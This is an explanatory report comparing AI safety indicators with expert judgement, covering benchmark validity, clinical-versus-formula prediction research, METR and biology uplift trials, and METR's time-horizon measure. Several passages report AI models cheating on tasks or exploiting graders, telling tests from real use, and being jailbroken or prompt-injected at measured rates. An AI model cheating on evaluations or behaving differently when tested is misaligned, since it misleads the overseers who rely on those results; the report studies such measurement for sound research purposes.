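# Measuring AI safety progress and risk: indicators compared with expert judgement

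## What safety indicators measure and why people want them

Safety indicators are quantities that researchers, companies and governments track to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming more or less dangerous. They include scores on tests of AI models, counts of accidents and misuse, grades that outside groups give AI companies, and statistics from model training. The alternative is to rely on expert judgement, but experts disagree widely about AI risk.

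It is easy to find evidence that risk from AI rose during 2026, and evidence that it fell. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, judged that AI systems were on the whole becoming more reliable and secure. They also reported that testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reported that misuse had grown steeply and that new AI models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. That increase could mean either more or less risk, since whoever finds a vulnerability can patch it or exploit it.

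### Indicators and the things they stand for

Nobody can observe risk directly. It combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the gravest harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can count how often they occur. An indicator is a quantity that people can observe repeatedly and treat as a sign of something they cannot observe. For example, the AI security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results. In one test, it gives AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheats. People want to know whether the agent would cut corners when somebody depends on it, and that share is the indicator.

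A proxy is what someone measures in place of the thing they want to know. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides every benchmark, or standardised test for AI, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. The task and the metric together form the proxy, which can mislead. For instance, examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

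Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. Safety tests have particular trouble achieving it. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user has reframed it several times. The refusal rate then measures real behaviour, but not the behaviour the model's buyer needs to know about. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example.

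How can anyone check a test against a property that nobody can see? *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two checks from psychology. Under convergent validity, tests of the same property should give similar results. Under discriminant validity, tests of different properties should not all rise and fall together. Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, for example, ought to rank models in roughly the same order, while neither need agree with its test of cheating. The usual mathematical form of the idea is a factor model:

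x_j = λ_j1 f_1 + … + λ_jk f_k + e_j

Here x_j is a model's score on test j, each f is a hidden property, each λ is a weight for how strongly that property affects the score, and e_j covers chance and anything specific to that test. Researchers need more tests than hidden properties, and they estimate the weights from the correlations between scores. If one f accounted for nearly all the variation in scores, five "safety" tests would all measure mostly the same property, and researchers could not tell from the correlations alone whether that property was safety or general ability.

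Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. It is a weak point of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Bengio and colleagues note that results can depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A fall in successful attacks from one year to the next may therefore reflect a different team. Many benchmark developers also do not check whether differences in results are due to chance. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a multiple-choice exam that models can pass by a shortcut will give consistent but inflated scores.

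Indicators also differ in when they change. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists took up the subject. The posts came before the press coverage but not necessarily before the harm, since some of the posters may already have been dependent. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred. Casper and Mindermann also cite an estimate that realistic AI-made videos appearing to depict child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, a rise that implies a very low starting count.

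### Capability, propensity, safeguards and exposure

The danger an AI system poses can be separated into four factors. Capability is what the system can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in more than one way. A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour. Exposure is how widely people use the system and what they permit it to do.

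Bengio and colleagues use a similar division for loss of control, their term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues describe the environment by how important the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what actions it is authorised to take. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has more opportunity to copy itself than a customer service chatbot. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful intent, so safeguards matter more than they do for loss of control and the model's own propensities matter less.

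A rough sum shows why no single series can stand for risk. Take the expected number of harmful events in a year to be

N × a × s × c

where N is the number of times people use a system, a is the share of uses in which the user or the system sets out on a harmful course, s is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and c is the chance that the system is able to carry the attempt through. Suppose a developer halves s. Every test of its safeguards will show improvement. If use grows fourfold over the same period and nothing else changes, harmful events still double. The sum flatters reality, too, because it leaves out severity and treats the factors as independent. A more capable model may be better at evading safeguards, and its owners may trust it with wider permissions.

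Published indicators mostly cover one or two of these factors. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Price is a sensible measure of a safeguard, but it doesn't show how useful the assistance would be or how many people would seek it. A weak model that is cheap to break may do less damage than a strong one that is expensive to break.

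A safety indicator can measure less than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so an agent that does damage while pursuing a legitimate goal could score well. The company's launch article mentions recent incidents of this kind and calls the index a first step.

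Results can also differ a good deal between tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* draws this lesson from Gray Swan's figures. Rates of cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hostile instructions placed in a prompt succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures do not quite prove the point, because the article names different models for each test, but they do put one Google model at the bad end of the first list and another at the good end of the second.

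### The families of indicator

| Family | What people count | Who counts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tasks a model completes, or the length of task it can finish | Developers, academics, independent evaluators, government institutes | Around major model releases |
| Behaviour tests | Share of runs in which a model cheats or deceives | Developers, outside testers such as Gray Swan | Around new releases |
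| Safeguard tests | The chance or the cost of breaking a model's refusals | Developers, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis | New releases or new editions |
| Use and access | Users, and the permissions they grant | Survey researchers, companies with usage data | Irregularly |
| Incident records | Known harms and near misses | Databases, charities, journalists, companies | Continuously, after the event |
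| Company scorecards | Published policies and practices, as grades | Civil-society groups | In periodic editions |
| Training statistics | Computing power, and log-perplexity (a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text) | Developers, outside estimators | During and after training |

The column listing who does the counting deserves some suspicion, since much of the testing, Kumari notes, remains inside the companies that build the models. Outside testing also has gaps. Gray Swan tests new releases and keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but its tracker lists 54 models for the chemical safeguard test and only 20 for cheating. Measuring a trend requires running the same test on old and new models.

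The right frequency depends on how fast one expects AI to change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that yearly assessments will come too slowly if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, and they would rather follow several imperfect signals at once than trust one definitive metric. (Language models drafted most of that study, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, directed, checked and revised it.)

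### Why people want them

The most obvious reason to want indicators is early warning. Sarma and colleagues propose observable triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. They regard the automation of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. Developers are best placed to track this automation, but competition gives them reasons not to disclose it. Regulators and companies can also attach a threshold to an indicator, a level at which a stated action is supposed to follow.

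Indicators also help people judge whether an intervention worked. A laboratory that retrains a model to behave better needs to measure the relevant behaviour before and after. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so anyone who checked only the benchmarks would have missed the harm.

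People also want safety indicators for accountability. Developers know which problems turned up in training and how their models did on internal tests, but outsiders often do not. Published indicators narrow that gap and help voters judge whether a government has delivered the improvement it promised. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so developers that fall short cannot easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet. However, a company that is being graded has a motive to raise its grade in the easiest way, whether or not safety improves (a problem known as Goodhart's law).

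Finally, indicators give people who disagree something to check. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment, all of which produce evidence that both sides can examine over time. This benefit is limited, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Indicators probably help most when each side has written down in advance which results would change its mind.

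### What counts as intuition

The usual alternative to an indicator is intuition, which covers practices of very different quality. At the low end, someone tries a chatbot, reads about an accident and forms an unaided impression, with no record of it and little chance of learning that it was wrong.

Trained experts sometimes notice a danger before anyone has thought to measure it. A virologist who reads a model's answers can tell whether they would help someone in a laboratory, and a skilled red-teamer can adapt an attack to the system being tested, which is impossible with a fixed list of questions.

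Structured elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts, with written questions and a rule for combining the answers. In the Delphi method, for instance, a panel answers a series of questionnaires and works towards consensus. Structure does not remove every weakness. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing the same question differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years when experts are asked when human-level AI will arrive.

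Indicators also depend on judgement, since a person chooses the tasks and decides what counts as cheating. The percentages in the review by Bean and colleagues, for example, come from 29 experts who read papers and answered set questions about them. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is only moderate, but reporting it helps readers decide how far to trust the reviewers.

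The claim that measurement beats intuition is much bolder when the alternative is a structured panel that has already seen the test results than when it is an unaided impression. For each kind of evidence, it therefore matters both whether the indicator tracks risk and whether people who use it decide better than people who rely on judgement. An indicator may track risk closely and add nothing to what a well-informed expert already knew, and a crude one may still be worth having where the available judgement is worse.

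## Experiments that compare human judgement with measurement

Psychologists have compared human judgement with measurement since at least the 1950s, mostly in experiments that use facts about a person, such as test scores and a case history, to predict how that person will turn out. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an overall view. Mechanical prediction combines the facts using a fixed formula or rule, so anyone who applies it to the same case gets the same answer.

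### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

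Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians did better in 8 (about 6%), and 65 showed no difference. Grove and colleagues report that formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), had called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one, which is accurate, although the two methods were equal in about half of the studies.

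When a formula and an expert perform equally well, the formula may still be the better choice because it is usually cheaper. Lenders, for example, have largely replaced loan officers with formulas, and Kahneman and Klein say this has made decisions faster, fairer and cheaper.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl set out conditions for a fair comparison between an expert and a formula. Both must work from the same data. Researchers must also test the formula on cases they did not use to build it, because its accuracy on the original sample may only reflect quirks of that sample.

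### Why a crude formula can beat the expert who designed it

Most of these formulas are linear models. They multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_M z_M

Each z is a fact expressed as its distance from the average in standard deviations, each w is a weight, and M is the number of facts. In a "proper" model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked what happens when every fact gets the same weight instead.

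One of his cases came from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated applicants, and faculty members later rated the students it had admitted. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equal-weight sum of exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.48. (Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use, so the 0.19 is shaky.) Other comparisons that he collected point the same way:

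| What people had to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even the best of these correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained. A dean told Dawes that doubling the committee's performance meant little because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the remaining variation, when much of it was probably due to chance.

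Dawes argues that equal weights can beat experts because experts are good at choosing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did.

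Inconsistency explains part of this. A person who sees the same case twice often reaches different conclusions, while a formula never does. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own past diagnoses. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so they most likely did better because they applied each clinician's usual policy consistently.

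Adding facts together also cancels some of the error in each. Suppose the M facts have an average correlation r with the outcome and an average correlation c with one another. The correlation of their equal-weight sum with the outcome is then

R = r × √( M / (1 + (M − 1)c) )

With three facts, r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, R is about 0.44, well above the 0.3 for a typical fact alone. If the three are the same fact under different names, c is 1 and R falls back to 0.3. R therefore rises more when the facts are varied, and adding a fourth test of the same behaviour raises it very little.

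The exact weights matter less than one might expect. For two unrelated facts X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though they give the facts opposite priorities. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per fact to do better than equal weights. His examples fit that rule fairly well. Equal weights did better on the student grades, which came from 90 students and 10 facts, and fitted weights did better on the psychiatric diagnoses, which came from 861 patients and 11 test scores.

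It is sometimes right to overrule a formula. Meehl imagined one that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury is decisive and the formula does not account for it. Likewise, an AI evaluator who discovers that a model saw the answers to a test during training should discard the score. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions, and made more predictions worse than they made better.

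### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite experiences of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

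Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns, and long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Researchers who asked them about specific cases identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

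Long-range political forecasting offers experts neither regular patterns to learn from nor prompt feedback on their predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. In the early 20th century, one physician believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease.

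Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. They also note that professionals are rarely expert at all of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

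### What carries over to AI risk

We cannot conclude that a formula could predict an AI catastrophe better than an expert could. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify developing it, and conditions stable enough that it will not soon be obsolete. There is no record of AI catastrophes to supply outcomes or similar cases, and AI changes within months.

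Indicators and expert judgement both lack the feedback from outcomes that made them useful in earlier comparisons. Nobody has repeatedly predicted AI catastrophes and then found out who was right, so a researcher may know a great deal about how language models work and still have no trained intuition about whether they will cause a disaster.

Dawes offers a partial solution, because an equal-weight formula needs no record of outcomes. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and ballistics experts argued for each side's choice. Two researchers asked policymakers what they cared about, and found that it was mainly stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those points alone. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, the researchers weighted all three equally, and found a bullet that scored better on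 all three than the one in use. The city council accepted it.

The same method would let people combine several safety indicators openly and consistently. However, equal weights work only if someone knows whether a rise in each indicator means more safety or less, and in AI safety that is often disputed. The growing number of software vulnerabilities that AI finds is one example. Ballistics experts could test bullets, but an AI expert who misreads an indicator in this way may never find out, and the formula will repeat the error each time it is used.

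People can get quick feedback on some narrower questions about AI. A red-teamer who tries to break a model's safeguards learns within minutes whether the attempt worked, and probably becomes skilled at it. Experiments can settle other questions, such as whether AI helps people write software or do laboratory biology. Both questions are relevant to risk. For example, AI that speeds up programmers may also speed up AI research.

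### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their own projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

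Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not inflate their output by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. The developers recorded their own hours on each task, and screen recordings let the researchers check that they had followed the rules. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

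| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need about 46 minutes with AI but needed about 71. With only 16 people, the measurement is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The slowdown might therefore have been tiny, but every forecast lies far outside that interval.

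The developers' estimate afterwards is the most striking number. They were experts in their own projects and had just done the work, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why: developers who finish a task with AI never do the same task without it, so their daily work gives them no comparison to learn from.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the experiment that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the other ten. Several of the five were specific to the setting, and they caution against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models. The projects were large and old, with strict standards for new code, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

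The speed result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. For developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

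METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers declined to take part in a study that would make them work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the measured speed-up is probably too small. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* gives METR's overall view that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The experiment had become harder to run because its participants already believed that the tools worked. They may well have been right, but the first trial gives a reason not to rely on their belief alone.

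Data from ordinary work are easier to collect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all risen several times faster than output. Someone who counted only output would have recorded a clear success. The figures have no randomised comparison group, so other changes at the developers' companies may account for part of these increases.

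The lasting finding from the METR trial is the gap between how developers thought AI affected their speed and the measured effect. This matters for AI safety because AI developers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their own research are obvious evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating. Based on the trial, these impressions could be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work.

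### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do very well on written biology tests, outperforming experts on some. Many people fear that they could therefore help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this inference directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone.

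The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so that refusals would not hide what they could contribute. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

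The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Nine successes are too few to conclude much from, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, which they decided to do after seeing the data. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

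Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast that 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group would succeed. The researchers had planned for even higher rates, 40.4% and 18.8%. Both sets of figures were far too high, particularly for the AI group. The forecasters' estimate of AI's relative benefit was less clearly wrong. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the model's interval for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The forecasters overrated what novices could do in eight weeks, and they may also have overrated the AI.

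Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to find it less helpful. The METR developers, by contrast, still believed that AI had helped them after they used it. One possible reason for the difference is that the lab participants got clearer feedback, since dead cells in a dish are an obvious sign of failure.

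The trial shows a limit to inferring danger from written tests, because models' high scores do not translate directly into success for novices. The experts who write test questions know the right terms and can recognise a bad answer, which novices often could not do. The models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work also requires manual skills that a demonstration may teach better than text.

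Written tests could still be useful indicators despite the trial's results, because a score that overstates the danger at any given time could still rise and fall with it. Checking this would require several trials of models with different scores, but researchers have only one trial, in which participants could switch among models. The trial also does not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. A determined group might include a trained biologist, spend longer than eight weeks or use the models more skilfully than the trial's AI group, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the models to examine. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder.

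### What trials cost

Randomised trials are the best way to learn whether AI changes what people can do, but they take a lot of money and participants' time. The METR developers spent roughly 490 hours on their tasks, which at $150 an hour comes to more than $70,000, excluding research salaries. The biology participants attended 37 sessions on average. Together they worked more than 22,000 hours and had nine successes.

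Effects are harder to detect when the outcome is rare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the biology trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For a 90% chance, a standard sample-size formula gives more than 400 people per group at the internet group's success rate. Studies that measure intermediate steps instead need fewer participants, because many more people reach those steps, but the steps are only a proxy for success, since people can pass several without finishing.

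Trials also take time. The biology study ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Its participants worked mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, because GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. By publication, developers had released specialised biology systems that make fewer errors of the kind that had held participants back. METR's second experiment had a different problem by then, because fewer software developers would agree to work without AI.

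Nobody can repeat trials on this scale for every new model, so they are more useful as occasional checks on cheaper indicators. A check made in 2025 provides little evidence about a 2026 model unless someone knows how the indicator relates to the real outcome.

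## Measuring how capable AI systems are

Most of the inexpensive indicators that such trials could check are tests of capability. Their main weakness is that once models learn to pass a test (the test becomes "saturated"), researchers write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at a chart of scores in 2013, who might have guessed how well computers would recognise speech in 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

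### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR proposed a scale that can stay the same while the tests change. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR starts with tasks that a computer can grade, most of them in software. The original suite joined three sets, as Second Thoughts explains. One contains 66 single steps of a developer's work, each taking between 1 and 30 seconds. At the hard end, RE-Bench contains AI research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and records each success or failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

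p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Statisticians commonly fit this S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes.

On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve relating task length to the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so (289/27)^k = 4 and k is about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

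| Time a skilled person needs | Opus 4.5's success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, discusses what a figure like "4 hours and 50 minutes" means. The figure measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the model works alone, and the model may finish much sooner. The model also fails half of the tasks of that length, so people can't hand over five-hour jobs without checking the results.

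The 99% horizon of seven seconds in the top row of the table is not reliable. It comes from the formula, which mostly reflects tasks on which the model succeeds some of the time. Failures on very short tasks may have other causes, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty grader, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the same curve. METR would need a great many short, flawless tasks to measure a 1% failure rate properly.

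Many safety questions are about the high-reliability end of the curve. A company that lets an agent change its live systems thousands of times a week cares whether the agent fails once in a hundred times or once in a hundred thousand. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that users need a higher success rate when failure is costly or success is hard to verify. According to the same discussion, the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together and then appeared to separate. If the 50% horizon rises faster than the 80% horizon, k falls, and the headline figure will exaggerate how much more people can safely delegate.

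An attacker who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may be content with a success rate as low as 33%, since at least one of three independent attempts would then work about 70% of the time. But this rate is an average over tasks, and a model might score 33% by solving a third of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case trying again gains nothing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running each task repeatedly, but not from the horizon alone.

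### What happens when the tasks run out

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled roughly every five months over this period. However, the last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

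The noise comes from METR's method, which estimates a model's ability from the tasks it can do and the tasks it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When a model fails very few tasks, horizons of 50 and 500 hours predict nearly the same results, so METR cannot tell from the data which is right. METR had already acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2025) that most tasks behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less, and that it was building longer ones. Even the newer suite has few tasks that take people more than 16 hours.

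By June 2026 the problem had become severe. METR published three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks: 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours. They differed in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest reading is 24 times the lowest, which would be nearly two years of progress at the rate in Lee's figures. None of the scoring methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a flaw in the grader may itself take considerable skill.

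METR has since tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 when humans do the work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, but it calls this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of roughly 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

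That is one task, but it suggests much less impressive progress than a 71-hour horizon does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the same complaint more broadly. Using figures that OpenAI has released about its own staff's work, he argues that AI completes far shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, the practical horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to task selection, because tasks that a computer can grade have clear goals and endings, which real research often lacks.

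His evidence is closer to what people want to know, but less controlled. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate. If they hand over harder jobs as models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' actual ability. Both series can be accurate for the tasks they cover. Using METR's horizon to estimate how soon AI could run a research project alone means extrapolating from tidy tasks to messy ones as well as from short tasks to long ones.

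The chart's fame also makes its scores harder to interpret, because developers who want a high score have a reason to train on tasks like METR's. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's horizon scores.

### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks. It treats each model as having one hidden ability and each benchmark as having a difficulty, and fits both at once:

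score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

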